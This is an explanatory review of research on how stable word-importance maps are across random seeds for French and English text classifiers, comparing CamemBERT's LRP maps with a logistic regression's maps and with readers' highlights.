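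Since all the models classified the same 1,000 articles, a better test would count the articles that one model got right and the other got wrong. The best model's lead of 12 articles would be significant after all if this count were 36 or lower, and not otherwise. The papers don't give the count. However, comparing the best and worst of 100 models exaggerates the difference, because they will differ by luck even if all 100 are equally good. Bogaert and colleagues point out that whether models count as "equivalent" also depends on the size of the test set, since more articles would make smaller differences significant.

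These problems don't seem serious, because the disagreement between word maps doesn't appear to depend on which models one includes. Bogaert and colleagues repeated their measurement with seven sets of models and got similar results each time.

### How much the maps agreed

They made this measurement on two news texts of 49 and 51 words. They correlated the maps from one half of the models with those from the other half, so identical maps would score 1 and unrelated maps 0.

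| Set of models | Accuracy (%) | z, their formula | z, usual formula | Correlation, text 1 | Correlation, text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 93.1–96.6 | 5.01 | 3.54 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 150 closest in accuracy | 94.5–95.9 | 2.07 | 1.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 150 most accurate | 95.0–96.6 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 100 closest in accuracy | 95.0–95.7 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 100 most accurate | 95.4–96.6 | 1.94 | 1.37 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
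| 50 closest in accuracy | 95.3–95.6 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 50 most accurate | 95.7–96.6 | 1.48 | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The 50 models closest in accuracy differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, and their maps agree no better than those of all 200. A stricter definition of equivalence would therefore not have removed the disagreement. The 50 most accurate models agree slightly more than the others, but the confidence intervals overlap.

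For the 100 most accurate models, the confidence intervals run from 0.07 to 0.23 for the first text and from 0.35 to 0.49 for the second. Both exclude 0, so the maps are not arbitrary, but the models agree only weakly on which words matter. Since this correlation is close to S/(S + N), the two values correspond to SNRs of about 0.18 and 0.73. Even in the second text, a word's weight varied more from seed to seed than the mean weights varied from word to word. The second text's SNR is about four times the first's, although both are news texts of nearly the same length, and two texts are too few to explain the difference.

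A few outliers among many similar maps could also produce a low correlation, and one could then discard them. To check this, Bogaert and colleagues looked at individual maps of a news passage about a motion from the socialist opposition. The models with seeds 1 and 2 gave most weight to punctuation, to conjunctions such as *que* ("that") and *et* ("and"), and to the opening words of clauses. The model with seed 3 gave most weight to the political actors, *partis* ("parties"), *gouvernement* ("government") and *l'Union européenne* ("the European Union"). All three correctly labelled the passage as news. A reader would think that CamemBERT recognises news by sentence structure if they saw the first map, but by subject matter if they saw the third. The logistic regression also labelled the passage correctly, and its map highlighted mostly quotation marks and verbs.

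These maps show that explanations of the same decision can be quite different for two equally accurate transformers, but not how often this happens. The 100 models might fall into a few groups, such as one whose maps emphasize structure and one whose maps emphasize subject. If so, a reader could look at one typical map from each group. Bogaert later plotted 100 maps of a text in two dimensions to look for such groups and saw no clear ones, though he did not take the analysis further.

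### The comparison on 20 texts

Bogaert and Standaert chose 20 compatible texts from the test set, ten with fewer than 50 words and ten with more than 400. For each text, they had 100 transformer maps and one linguistic attention map. The linguistic maps come from the regression with 18 features according to the paper, but from a version with nine more according to Bogaert's thesis. The accuracy reported in the paper, about 89%, fits the 18-feature version slightly better.

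Their plot of one short text shows that the noise varies from word to word. The 100 transformers gave similar weights to *ouvert* ("open") but very different ones to *ce* ("this"), and a large share of the words got some weight. In the regression's map, every word that belongs to no feature has a weight of exactly 0.

The transformers' signal was lower than the regression's in both the short and the long text that Bogaert and Standaert present, however many models they averaged. If this was true even of the smallest sets, whose mean map is still close to a single map, then averaging is not the only cause, and the individual transformer maps must also have had less contrast.

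The two kinds of weight are on different scales, so the comparison after normalising is more informative. Bogaert and Standaert first kept only the highest weights in each transformer map, as many as there were shaded words in the regression's map. In the long text, the gap became smaller, but the transformers' signal was still substantially lower. The comparison is still not fully equal, because the transformers may keep different words. If each keeps its ten darkest words, their mean map may still cover thirty, while the regression's covers ten. Bogaert and Standaert also concede that removing the lower weights makes the transformers' maps less faithful.

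The paper presents these results as curves for example texts and gives no averages for all 20, so it's unclear how large the gap usually is, or whether it is similar in short and long texts once the maps are normalised. The finding that the transformers' signal is lower is therefore more certain than any estimate of the size of the gap.

The SNR was below 1 in both the short and the long text, at around 0.25. This figure also comes from example texts, and the two texts in the first study had SNRs of 0.18 and 0.73, which suggests that the ratio varies a lot. The 0.25 is therefore best read as a rough estimate, not a constant of CamemBERT.

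At this SNR, averaging forty models reduces the noise to a tenth of the signal. The expected correlation between the average of m maps and the average over an unlimited number of models is √(0.25m / (1 + 0.25m)). It rises from about 0.45 for a single model to 0.71 with four models, 0.95 with forty and 0.98 with a hundred. The number of models needed depends heavily on the text. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the signal would take about 14 models for the first study's second text and about 57 for its first.

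### What the maps cost

Bogaert and colleagues timed both kinds of model on a server with a single type of graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000:

| Step | Logistic regression | CamemBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15 minutes | 13 days |
| Training | 0.5 seconds per fit | 4 minutes per pass through the articles |
| Classifying 1,000 articles | 1.3 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| Making 1,000 word maps | 4 seconds | 4 minutes |

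A logistic regression has no pre-training in the usual sense, so the 15 minutes are probably the time it took to measure the features of all the articles. The 13 days must be an estimate, because the researchers did not pre-train CamemBERT themselves.

Training one transformer for two passes through the articles takes 8 minutes. Training forty takes 5 hours and 20 minutes, and training all 200 takes almost 27 hours. Once the models are trained, making forty maps of one article takes about ten seconds. A newsroom with a suitable graphics card could therefore train enough copies of CamemBERT overnight to get a fairly stable mean map. This would be impractical for much larger models. If training time grew in proportion to size, a model with 1,000 times as many parameters would take more than five days to train once, and forty copies would take over seven months on the same hardware.

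If the newsroom labels articles with one of the forty transformers, even a stable mean map may describe that model rather badly, because the map shows what such models typically rely on. The newsroom could instead let all forty vote on each article, but it would then have to run forty models for every decision. With the logistic regression, it would not need to train extra models or combine their votes.

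### Where the noise might come from

The experiment isolates the effect of the seed well. Every transformer had the same pre-training, training articles and settings, and LRP adds no randomness of its own, so the differences between the maps must come from the random choices in fine-tuning. How those choices lead to different maps is less clear.

The transformers may really reach the same label in different ways, and LRP may show this correctly. Bogaert and colleagues raise the possibility that word weights are instead too simple to capture what a transformer does. For example, a model might recognise opinion by a combination of an ironic phrase, a question and the order of the arguments. A word map has to spread this combination over single words, so a small change inside the model might shift the weight from one word to another even though the reasoning stays much the same. Bogaert and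 colleagues suggest testing this by checking whether models with fewer parameters have more stable maps. Their own experiment used one kind of transformer and one explanation method, so it cannot show which possibility is right. Bogaert and Standaert therefore say that their conclusion holds "unless other simple explanation tools lead to different conclusions".

They add that a single classification task is not enough evidence and that other datasets are needed. Telling opinion from news may be an especially noisy task, since the evidence for an opinion can be spread throughout an article. The language and the choice of compatible texts may also matter. Articles on which 100 models agree are likely to be the clearer cases, so the experiment leaves open how stable the maps are when the models disagree, which is probably when a reader would most want an explanation.

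No readers took part in either study, so the results don't show whether the variation makes the explanations less plausible. Bogaert and colleagues give a legal example of when the variation would be a problem. If equally accurate versions of an automated system gave many different reasons for the same verdict, showing all of them to the person being judged would hardly make the verdict comprehensible, and showing only one would be partly arbitrary, even if it sounded convincing. They would be less worried if the reasons fell into a few groups that matched defensible readings of the law, though settling on one explanation would still be hard.

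The transformers' word maps still contained enough information for Bogaert to find new features for the logistic regression, so he does not conclude that people should stop using them. He recommends measuring the noise first and training more models when the noise is higher.

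## Tests on other tasks, training set-ups and explanation methods

Later experiments varied the task, the training and the explanation method to find out why the 200 transformers' word maps differ. Most of these experiments are by the same Belgian group and still use LRP, while other researchers have mainly compared explanation methods.

### Sentences with one decisive word

If LRP itself caused the disagreement, the maps should disagree even when a model can use only one word to classify a sentence. Loncour and colleagues built such a case from 10,000 ten-word English sentences. The only difference between the two classes was that sentences in one contained the name "John" and sentences in the other contained "James". The researchers fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, an English model with the same design as CamemBERT, and kept 100, all of which labelled every test sentence correctly.

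The maps were almost identical. Their MCWME, the average correlation between one model's map and the mean map of the others, was close to 1. In his master's thesis, *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, Loncour (2025) found that the name was the darkest word in every model's map of every text he examined. So LRP doesn't distort the weights by itself, at least when the evidence is this simple.

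One very dark word dominates a correlation, so a score near 1 is easier to reach here than it looks. Suppose the name has a weight of 1 in every map, and the other nine words have random weights around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two such maps correlate at about 0.97, even though their weights for the other nine words are unrelated.

Loncour and colleagues then shuffled the words of every sentence and trained new models. The maps became slightly less stable, even though word order is irrelevant for finding a name. The difference was statistically significant for all but one of the 80 texts, but so small that Loncour had to zoom in on scores between 0.96 and 1 to make it visible. With sentences of 50 words, he found hardly any difference between normal and shuffled order. He guesses that maps of longer texts are noisier even without shuffling, because every extra word adds a small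 random weight.

Punctuation had a similar effect. When Bogaert added a full stop to every sentence in both classes, stability fell and the last word, which shares its weight with the full stop, became darker. He suggests that some attention heads default to punctuation when the task doesn't need them. Some of the weight that the French transformers gave to punctuation may have the same cause, in which case it would not be evidence about how journalists write.

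Bogaert concludes more broadly from these small effects that either the LRP weights include words that played no part in the decision, or the models use more words than they need. In the second case, a model could use "John" alone or combine it with another word. That other word might differ between seeds, so faithful maps of the models would differ too. The stability scores can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

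### A class defined by a missing word

The same series of experiments produced the MCWME of about 0.7 for the class in which a random word replaced "John". Loncour noticed a flaw in this test. The darkest word in that class was usually the random substitute, so the models had apparently learned to detect a word that didn't fit its sentence, and the class had a kind of marker after all.

He therefore made a version with 50-word texts in which he deleted the name. The words next to the gap got no special weight, and the MCWME averaged about 0.6, with a low of about 0.45. The models still labelled almost every text correctly, so high accuracy does not guarantee stable maps.

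A word map can only shade words that appear in the text, and this limits simple models just as much. A logistic regression could solve the task with a single feature, the number of times "John" occurs. For a text without the name, its linguistic attention map would be perfectly stable but would give every word a weight of 0.

### Does a harder task mean less stable maps?

Loncour and colleagues also trained models to sort abstracts of scientific papers into astrophysics and number theory. The models were 99.8% accurate, compared with about 96% on the French news task, and their maps were significantly more stable. The researchers attribute this to vocabulary. Words such as "galaxy" rarely appear in number theory papers, whereas telling opinion from news may depend more on how words relate to each other. But the abstracts were in English and less than half as long (148 word pieces on average,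 against 339), and the task used a different pre-trained model. The researchers concede that such factors may play a role.

Loncour's thesis contains a comparison without these differences. He cut the news articles to 50 words and compared them with 50-word French film reviews from the website AlloCiné, using CamemBERT for both. Labelling the reviews as positive or negative was harder, with 87.5% accuracy against 90.9% for the news articles. Yet the maps were about equally stable, with scores for the reviews around 0.5. Loncour concludes that difficulty and stability are separate. His missing-word texts, which were easy to label but had unstable maps, support this conclusion.

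Both results would make sense if stability depends on how many different words could justify a label. In a review that calls a film dull, lifeless and endless, each model can rely on a different adjective and still predict the right label. Loncour suggests varying the number of such words to see how stability changes, but did not test this.

In the news task, maps were also more stable for news reports than for opinion pieces. Loncour found this in 30 texts from each class, although he had expected the opposite because opinion pieces use more expressive wording. Bogaert got the same result with ten texts. The scores levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. Bogaert mentions that opinion pieces are longer, but Loncour's texts all had 50 words, so length can't fully explain the difference. Another possible reason is that news reports follow a more standard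 pattern.

### Freezing and rounding the transformer

Freezing the pre-trained layers and training only the classification head removes much of the disagreement without changing the task. In *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*, Bogaert and Standaert trained frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of CamemBERT on the French news task, with 200 seeds each, and kept 100 models of each kind.

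They also shrank the finished models by rounding each weight to four bits, a common method called quantisation, using two number formats, FP4 and NF4. They wanted to know whether stability depends on the fine-tuning surface, the number of bits that fine-tuning can change.

| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Fine-tuning surface (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | 96.0 | 3.5 billion |
| Fully fine-tuned, FP4 | 96.7 | 74 million |
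| Fully fine-tuned, NF4 | 96.1 | 74 million |
| Frozen | 96.0 | 18 million |
| Frozen, FP4 | 95.2 | 2.4 million |
| Frozen, NF4 | 95.1 | 2.4 million |

The frozen models were exactly as accurate on average as the fully fine-tuned ones, and their maps were much more stable. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert kept only the seven highest weights in each map of a 51-word text. The maps of the 100 frozen models had ten different top-weighted words in total, compared with seven if they had agreed completely, while those of the fully fine-tuned models included most of the words in the text. In Bogaert's thesis, the fully fine-tuned models had an MCWME of about 0.5 on long texts and 0.7 on short ones, and the frozen models scored higher no matter how many words he kept. Freezing lowered the noise but did not significantly change the signal, so the mean map did not gain contrast.

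A frozen transformer is about seven percentage points more accurate than the logistic regression, and its word-level explanations vary far less between random seeds than those of a fully fine-tuned transformer. This weakens the supposed trade-off between accuracy and stable explanations.

Bogaert and Standaert think freezing layers hides the problem more than it solves it, unless someone can explain the frozen layers by other means. Those layers also came out of a random training process, and a CamemBERT pre-trained with another seed might produce quite different maps. Checking this by pre-training 100 models, at 13 days per run, would take about three and a half years on the server used in the paper.

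A second reason for caution is that a model with no noise can still be hard to understand. Replacing the classification head with a logistic regression on the 768 numbers that the frozen layers produce for each text would make the noise exactly 0, as with any logistic regression. But the model would be no easier to understand than before. Nobody knows what most of those numbers stand for, whereas every coefficient in Escouflaire's model belongs to a feature that a linguist can name.

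The maps of frozen and fully fine-tuned models also highlight different words, so choosing a frozen model for its stability changes the explanation too. In a short news item about the police, the frozen models gave more weight to *policiers* ("police officers") and *chargé* ("rushed"), while the fully fine-tuned models gave more to *selon les journalistes* ("according to the journalists") at the end.

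Rounding did not reduce the noise, and in the frozen models it tended to make individual words' weights vary more. Bogaert and Standaert conclude that the fine-tuning surface is a poor predictor of stability. They suspect that even a rounded transformer relies on features of the text that can't be reduced to single words. A simpler explanation is that they rounded the model's weights after training, when the seed had already affected them. Fine-tuning a model already in a low-precision format would test their idea better.

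### Do simple and deep models pick the same words?

All these experiments use LRP. Comparisons using other explanation methods began earlier and mostly use one trained model of each kind. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compared two older kinds of classifier, a support vector machine (SVM) and XGBoost, with two neural networks, one of them the transformer BERT. The comparison covered restaurant reviews, film reviews and fake hotel reviews. The SVM, like logistic regression, has one coefficient per word, while XGBoost combines many decision trees.

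The word weights came from the models' built-in measures, LIME and SHAP. The built-in weights were the SVM's coefficients, a measure of each word's usefulness in XGBoost's trees, and the neural networks' attention scores. LIME makes many copies of a text with words removed, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results. SHAP divides the difference between the output for a text and the average output among its words, according to how much each word changes the output in combination with the others.

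For one restaurant review, the ten words ranked as most important depend on both the model and the explanation method. The SVM's and BERT's lists share only "quick" with the built-in weights, but share "and", "fresh" and "favorite" with LIME. For the same model, the lists from the two methods have five words in common for the SVM and one for BERT.

Lai and colleagues also found that, with every explanation method they used, the SVM and XGBoost shared more important words with each other than with the neural networks. The models' important words generally overlapped more under LIME and SHAP than under the built-in weights, probably because LIME depends only on a model's predictions, not on how it works. For a single model, the important words varied most between methods when the model was a neural network. Two models did not reliably share more important words when they gave a text the same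 label.

However, this design can't separate the effect of the kind of model from the effect of the random seed. Two copies of BERT trained with different seeds would probably have disagreed too, and Lai and colleagues did not measure how much. Some of the difference between simple and deep models may therefore be the noise that Bogaert and colleagues later found between copies of one transformer.

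### SHAP beside the coefficients of a logistic regression

The correct word weights for a transformer are unknown, but a logistic regression's coefficients can be read directly. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022) used these coefficients to check SHAP. They trained a logistic regression on news articles from reliable and unreliable outlets, with up to 30,000 words and short phrases as features, then ranked the features by coefficient and, separately, by average SHAP value.

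The lists of top features by SHAP and by coefficient overlapped most, at 58.8%, when each contained 17 features. The overlap was 35 to 40% for lists longer than 46. SHAP's top 50 omitted nearly all the outlet names, such as Breitbart and CNN, that were among the 50 largest coefficients, but included "the", which ranked 6,557th by coefficient. Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP might not be suitable for text.

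That conclusion is too strong, because the two rankings measure different things. For a linear model, as *Combat COVID-19 Infodemic Using Explainable Natural Language Processing Models* (2021) sets out, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

where βᵢ is the coefficient, xᵢ the feature's value in the text and E[xᵢ] its average value. Suppose an outlet's name has a coefficient of 8 but appears in only one article in 200, with a value of 0.2. Averaged over all articles, the size of its SHAP value is about 0.016. If "the" has a coefficient of only 0.5 but its value typically lies 0.05 from the average, it gets 0.025 and ranks higher. The name matters enormously in a few articles, and "the" matters slightly in nearly all of them.

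The formula also explains why the same word counted towards "reliable" in one article and "unreliable" in another, which Bašić and colleagues considered impossible. When a word is rarer in an article than on average, the bracket is negative and the word counts towards the opposite label. For logistic regression, software can calculate the SHAP values exactly, as *FakeSpotter* (2026) does for a recent misinformation detector, although the formula assumes that the features vary independently.

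A fairer check compares SHAP with what each feature contributed to one decision. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) did this in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* for a logistic regression that predicts from hospital notes whether a patient will die. On one example note, SHAP's list of top words matched the true list except for one word in each. LIME's list shared only two words with the true list. One note is little evidence, but it suggests that the choice of method can distort the explanation of even a simple model.

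Naylor and colleagues also scored the explanations of a transformer called BigBird. When they replaced about a tenth of the words with similar ones, BigBird's word weights changed far more than the logistic regression's. The sensitivity score was 21.5 for the better of two explanation methods for BigBird, against 1.8 for the regression's true contributions. But SHAP's approximation of those contributions scored 0.4, better than the true contributions. This makes the score a doubtful measure of an explanation's quality, so the difference between the models is weak support for a trade-off.

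### Stability of a model or of a method

More recent work disagrees about what unstable maps indicate. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) assumes that accurate models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model use comparable features, whatever their seed. On this assumption, a method is unreliable if it highlights different parts of a recording for different models. Bogaert and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models do use different features. The "John" and "James" sentences can't settle this, because they gave the models no real choice of which evidence to use.

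*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines which words and positions tend to get the highest weight in explanations of text models, across several models, methods and seeds. Some methods were more consistent across seeds than others, but the choice of model also affected the results. Even where the seeds disagreed, the explanations shared patterns that random weights would not produce.

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that a claim about stability is scientifically invalid unless researchers check it with several explanation methods or limit it explicitly to one. They compared three image classifiers on chest X-rays, all nearly perfect at the task. InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, but under Grad-CAM++ its stability score was 17.3% lower and DenseNet201 came first. This shows that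 changing the method can change which model ranks as most stable, but the networks and methods were all for images, so it doesn't show that the same would happen with text classifiers.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks many explanation methods. One of its scores, 1/(1 + drift), falls as explanations change more after a model is retrained or updated. SHAP and gradient-based methods were often unstable, but here too the data are images, sensor readings and time series instead of text.

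Bogaert and Standaert's original conclusion, with its caveat about other simple explanation tools, meets the weaker of Elangovan and Ting's two demands. But Bogaert and Standaert's comparison changed both the model and the explanation method, because each kind of classifier used a different method to produce maps. Applying SHAP to both would be a cleaner test. The transformers' noise might then be higher or lower than with LRP, but Bogaert leaves other explanation methods to future work.

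## How word weights compare with the words people highlight

Two people can agree that an article is opinion and still point to different words as the reason. If 100 equally accurate transformers also highlight different words, their disagreement may be no more of a defect than the readers' is, and it would be wrong to call it "noise". Barbara Plank popularised the term "human label variation" for a similar idea, that annotators who disagree about a label may be responding to a real ambiguity in the text. On this view, a logistic regression gains little by always highlighting the same words, because they reflect only one of several reasonable readings.

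Readers disagree about how subjective a text is. In *Unveiling subjectivity in press discourse* (Escouflaire, Descampe and Fairon, 2024), 36 journalism students rated excerpts from RTBF articles on a five-point scale from "totally objective" to "totally subjective". Ten of the students read a passage that compared the Fukushima disaster to an ancient tragedy, and their ratings covered all five points on the scale.

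If variation between seeds is like variation between readers, the models should disagree about as much as readers do, and on the same texts. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert and colleagues compared the two kinds of variation. Earlier work had mostly compared single explanations. In *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (2020), for instance, Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues measured the overlap between the words that people highlighted and those that neural networks highlighted. Such a comparison can't show whether another reader, or a model trained with another seed, would have picked the same words.

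### Ten excerpts, 42 readers and 100 models

Bogaert and colleagues took the opening lines of 30 opinion and 30 news articles from four Belgian outlets. Each excerpt had 69 to 129 tokens, counting both words and punctuation marks. Over four weeks, 26 journalism students labelled all 60 excerpts as opinion or news and highlighted whatever had led them to each label, in yellow (slightly important), orange (important) or red (very important). The researchers randomly picked five opinion and five news excerpts from those that all 26 students had labelled the same way. They gave these ten excerpts to 16 more people, including lawyers and IT specialists.

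They trained CamemBERT with 100 seeds on 8,000 articles from the same outlets and made LRP maps of the ten excerpts. They converted the readers' colours into weights of 0.33, 0.66 and 1, with 0 for unmarked words. They then calculated the MCWME (the average correlation of each map with the mean of the others) separately for readers and models. They included only maps from readers and models that gave the outlet's own label.

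All 26 students agreed on 16 of the 60 excerpts (27%). Even if each student independently gave an excerpt its usual label 95% of the time, all 26 would agree on only about 26% of excerpts. The 44 excerpts without full agreement were therefore not necessarily very ambiguous.

Still, the ten are clear cases, and readers agree much more on clear cases. Escouflaire and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. With the ratings grouped into low, medium and high subjectivity, alpha was 0.35 for all 150 of their excerpts and 0.755 for the 20 about which the students felt most confident. If agreement about words follows the same pattern, it should be highest on excerpts like these ten. The ten also leave out the ambiguous articles, where the argument from honest disagreement would be strongest.

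Readers can disagree even about texts that seem clear. The journalism students had labelled all ten excerpts unanimously, so the eleven labels that went against the majority must have come from the 16 later readers. Six of those labels were for one news report, which cites the financial regulator FSMA. More than a third of the later readers therefore took this report for opinion, although every student had called it news.

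### Where readers agree and where models agree

Readers marked fewer words than the models did, in fewer and longer stretches. They used red most often and yellow least. The models' weights had the opposite distribution, with many lightly shaded words and few dark ones. The format explains some of this difference, because a reader can highlight a whole phrase in one stroke, while LRP gives every word its own weight.

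When only the top word in each map counted, readers agreed with one another more than models did. The calculation puts readers at a disadvantage, so this result is stronger than it looks. A model's map has one darkest word, but a reader may have marked several words in red. Bogaert and colleagues therefore made one version of the reader's map for each red word, compared every version with the average of the other readers' versions, and averaged the results. If all the readers marked the same three words red in a 100-word excerpt, they would score only 0.57, whereas models with the same darkest word would score 1.

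When all words were counted, the models generally agreed more than the readers did. The models' scores levelled off at 0.6 to 0.8 for news, once each map kept about 60 words, and at 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion, once each kept about 20. At those scores, two transformers' maps typically correlate at around 0.35 to 0.65 for news and 0.15 to 0.25 for opinion. Readers scored 0.62 on one of the two excerpts whose explanations they agreed on most, so even there, two readers' maps would correlate at only about 0.4. By this measure, the transformers' disagreement is not out of proportion to people's.

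However, the all-words score is an imprecise measure of agreement for both groups. If one reader marks only "important" and another marks "it is important that" in the same colour, they have noticed the same thing, but in a 100-word text their maps correlate at 0.49. The models' score may instead be too high. CamemBERT tends to give extra weight to the first and last words of sentences, a known tendency of transformers that doesn't appear in the readers' maps. If all 100 models do this, their agreement rises even if those words have little to do with the label.

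Agreement also depended on the class of text. Models agreed more on news, as in Loncour's tests, but readers were slightly more consistent on opinion pieces. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that opinion pieces contain strong stylistic markers that readers easily spot, while the neutral style of news gives them fewer cues. The opposite patterns for models and readers count against treating the models' variation as a counterpart of human disagreement, though the evidence is thin, with only five excerpts per class.

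Readers and models also differ in which words they favour. The average maps of three excerpts show this:

| Excerpt | Readers marked most | Models weighted most |
|---|---|---|
| News report citing the FSMA | Sources (*FSMA*, *chiffres* "figures", *étude* "study"), dates, digits | Quotation marks, *commente* ("comments"), *ce lundi* ("this Monday"), *ces données* ("these data") |
| News report quoting a tweet | Quotation marks and reporting phrases such as *a-t-il indiqué sur Twitter* ("he said on Twitter") | The same, along with *vendredi* ("Friday"), *jeudi* ("Thursday"), *que* ("that") and *autorise* ("authorises") |
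| Opinion piece | Judging verbs such as *gausser* ("mock"), *feraient bien* ("would do well") and *riposter* ("retaliate") | Connectives such as *lorsque* ("when"), *toutefois* ("however") and *car* ("because"), and sentence boundaries |

Each average covers 100 models, so an unlucky seed can't explain these differences. The words also make some sense, since quotation marks and reporting verbs are recognised markers of news, and connectives are common in argument. CamemBERT seems to rely on real properties of the two genres, but often not the ones people mention.

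### An excerpt that split the models

All 42 readers agreed that one of the five opinion excerpts was opinion. Of the 100 models, 43 also labelled it as opinion and 57 labelled it as news. The models were trained on much longer texts, which may have made a single opening paragraph harder to classify, but the disagreement between them came only from their random seeds.

On average, the models that predicted news and those that predicted opinion gave strong weight to almost none of the same words. The news models gave most weight to *autorise*, the main verb of the only quoted sentence, and some to other words in the quotation, the reporting verb *confie* ("confides") and the name of the radio station where the remark was made. The opinion models gave most weight to *raison*, from *avoir raison de* ("to be right to"), which was also the readers' top word. They also gave weight to *être*, the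 verb before *insupportable* ("unbearable"), and to *absurdes* ("absurd"), which is in quotation marks and which readers seldom marked. Readers nearly always marked *Et oui* ("And yes"), which opens each of the last three sentences, and the opinion models gave it a little weight too.

The two maps do share the first two items of the text, an opening quotation mark and *Aujourd'hui* ("Today"). Both groups gave weight to these items whichever label they predicted, so Bogaert and colleagues suspect that the items received weight because of their position rather than their meaning.

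This excerpt fits poorly with the argument from honest disagreement. Readers saw no ambiguity in the label, and they agreed unusually well about the words, with a score of 0.62. The models split on one other excerpt, by 96 votes to 4, and these two excerpts were also the two on which readers' explanations agreed most. If the models' splits were unrelated to the readers' agreement, this match would occur only once in 45 times. That is weak evidence, because anyone who looks through ten texts will find some striking pattern. But it is the opposite of what one would expect if models with different seeds disagreed for the same reasons as people.

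The variation could be legitimate even if it isn't human-like, because different transformers may have found different valid cues. In his thesis, Bogaert argues that explanations that vary with the seed could be called more plausible, because people's explanations vary too, or less plausible, if the range of explanations is harder to interpret. Which is right depends on how plausibility is defined.

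### Word maps in four grades

Some of the gap between readers and models comes from their different scales. Readers marked words in one of three colours or left them blank, while an LRP weight can be any number between 0 and 1. Bogaert and colleagues therefore sorted the models' weights into the same four grades in two ways. The linear version divides the scale into four equal steps: weights up to 0.25 become blank, those up to 0.5 yellow, those up to 0.75 orange and the rest red. The human-aligned version copies the proportions of the readers' colours. For example, if readers marked eight words of an excerpt red, five orange and three yellow, the model's eight highest weights become red, the next five orange and the next three yellow.

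Grading brought the models' agreement scores closer to those of the readers, especially with the human-aligned version. It raised the score for the top word, where the models had agreed less than the readers, and lowered the score for all words, where they had agreed more. The remaining difference was not statistically significant on five of the ten excerpts. The models still agreed more than the readers on the other three news reports, and the two excerpts that had divided the models followed no clear pattern.

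The top-word score rises because grading gives words with similar weights the same grade, so several can tie for top. Suppose one model gives "outrageous" a weight of 0.95 and "absurd" 0.90, and another gives "shameful" 0.97 and "absurd" 0.93. Their top words differ, so the score is about 0. After grading, all of these words are red, and "absurd" counts as a top word for both models. In a 100-word text the score is now about 0.34, although neither model has changed. Bogaert and colleagues warn that a higher score does not necessarily mean more similar reasoning. They cite Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, who showed that tied values can mechanically inflate correlation-based scores.

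For the score on all words, grading loses information instead. Small weights all become blank, which removes the differences between them, and two nearly equal weights, such as 0.49 and 0.51, can be placed a whole grade apart.

The paper's abstract states that grading increases "similarity with human explanations", but the MCWME scores are weaker evidence of this than it suggests, because they were calculated within each group. They show that the models came to agree with each other about as much as readers do with one another, but two groups could have identical scores and highlight entirely different words. Bogaert and colleagues compared the words themselves only by eye, and grading made little difference to the average maps. The maps looked more like the readers' only when the researchers kept just the red words of the human-aligned version.

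According to the article, human-aligned maps could be more plausible without being less faithful, but Bogaert writes in the thesis that grading reduces faithfulness. The thesis is more convincing, because if a model spreads its decision over sixty words and the map shows only the sixteen that readers marked, the map hides how widely the decision is spread. The method also needs people to annotate each text first, so a newsroom could not apply it directly to a new article.

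### The logistic regression and the highlights

The study did not compare the logistic regression's word maps with the highlights, although the researchers had used that model's scores to select the 60 excerpts. Bogaert's thesis chapter on human annotators also uses only LRP maps. Escouflaire, Descampe and Fairon had announced in *Detecting opinion in news* (2022) that they would compare students' highlights with the words on which both the regression and CamemBERT rely. The slides of the talk by Escouflaire and colleagues describe this work as under way and give no results.

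A year later, *Mapping Subjectivity in Press Discourse* (Escouflaire, Descampe and Fairon, 2023) reported on the transformer only. CamemBERT and the students judged the same articles to be subjective, but different words seemed to influence them. The abstract of Escouflaire's thesis, *Opinion vs. information* (2025), covers the statistical classifiers, the annotation experiments and the explanations of CamemBERT, but mentions no comparison between the regression's maps and the highlights. So there is no published measurement of whether the regression's maps are closer than CamemBERT's to what readers highlight.

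In the closest thing to a direct comparison, Escouflaire and colleagues asked 36 students to highlight "indicators of subjectivity" in 150 excerpts and collected 4,722 highlights. The most frequent were the pronoun *on* (98 times), ellipses (96) and exclamation marks (80), all of which point to opinion in the logistic regression. The students' average ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with the regression's score and 0.67 with the outlet's own label. The regression scored whole articles while the students saw one paragraph from each, which probably lowered the correlation with its score.

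Escouflaire and colleagues conclude that readers rely on much the same indicators as the model. However, some of the most common highlights were *nous* ("we", 79 times), quotation marks (74) and *je* ("I", 34), which students marked as signs of subjectivity, while Escouflaire's published regression counts first-person pronouns and quotation marks towards news. When that regression labels an article as opinion, its linguistic attention map therefore gives *nous* no weight for being in the first person.

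For first-person pronouns, CamemBERT's weights are closer than logistic regression's to what readers highlight. *Explaining Explanations* (Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues, 2026) analysed LRP maps of 1,000 articles and found that the transformer gave high weights to these pronouns, among other words, in opinion pieces. This fits Escouflaire's suspicion that the pronouns in news reports mostly come from quotations. A transformer can distinguish a columnist's "I" from a quoted politician's, which a pronoun count doesn't do.

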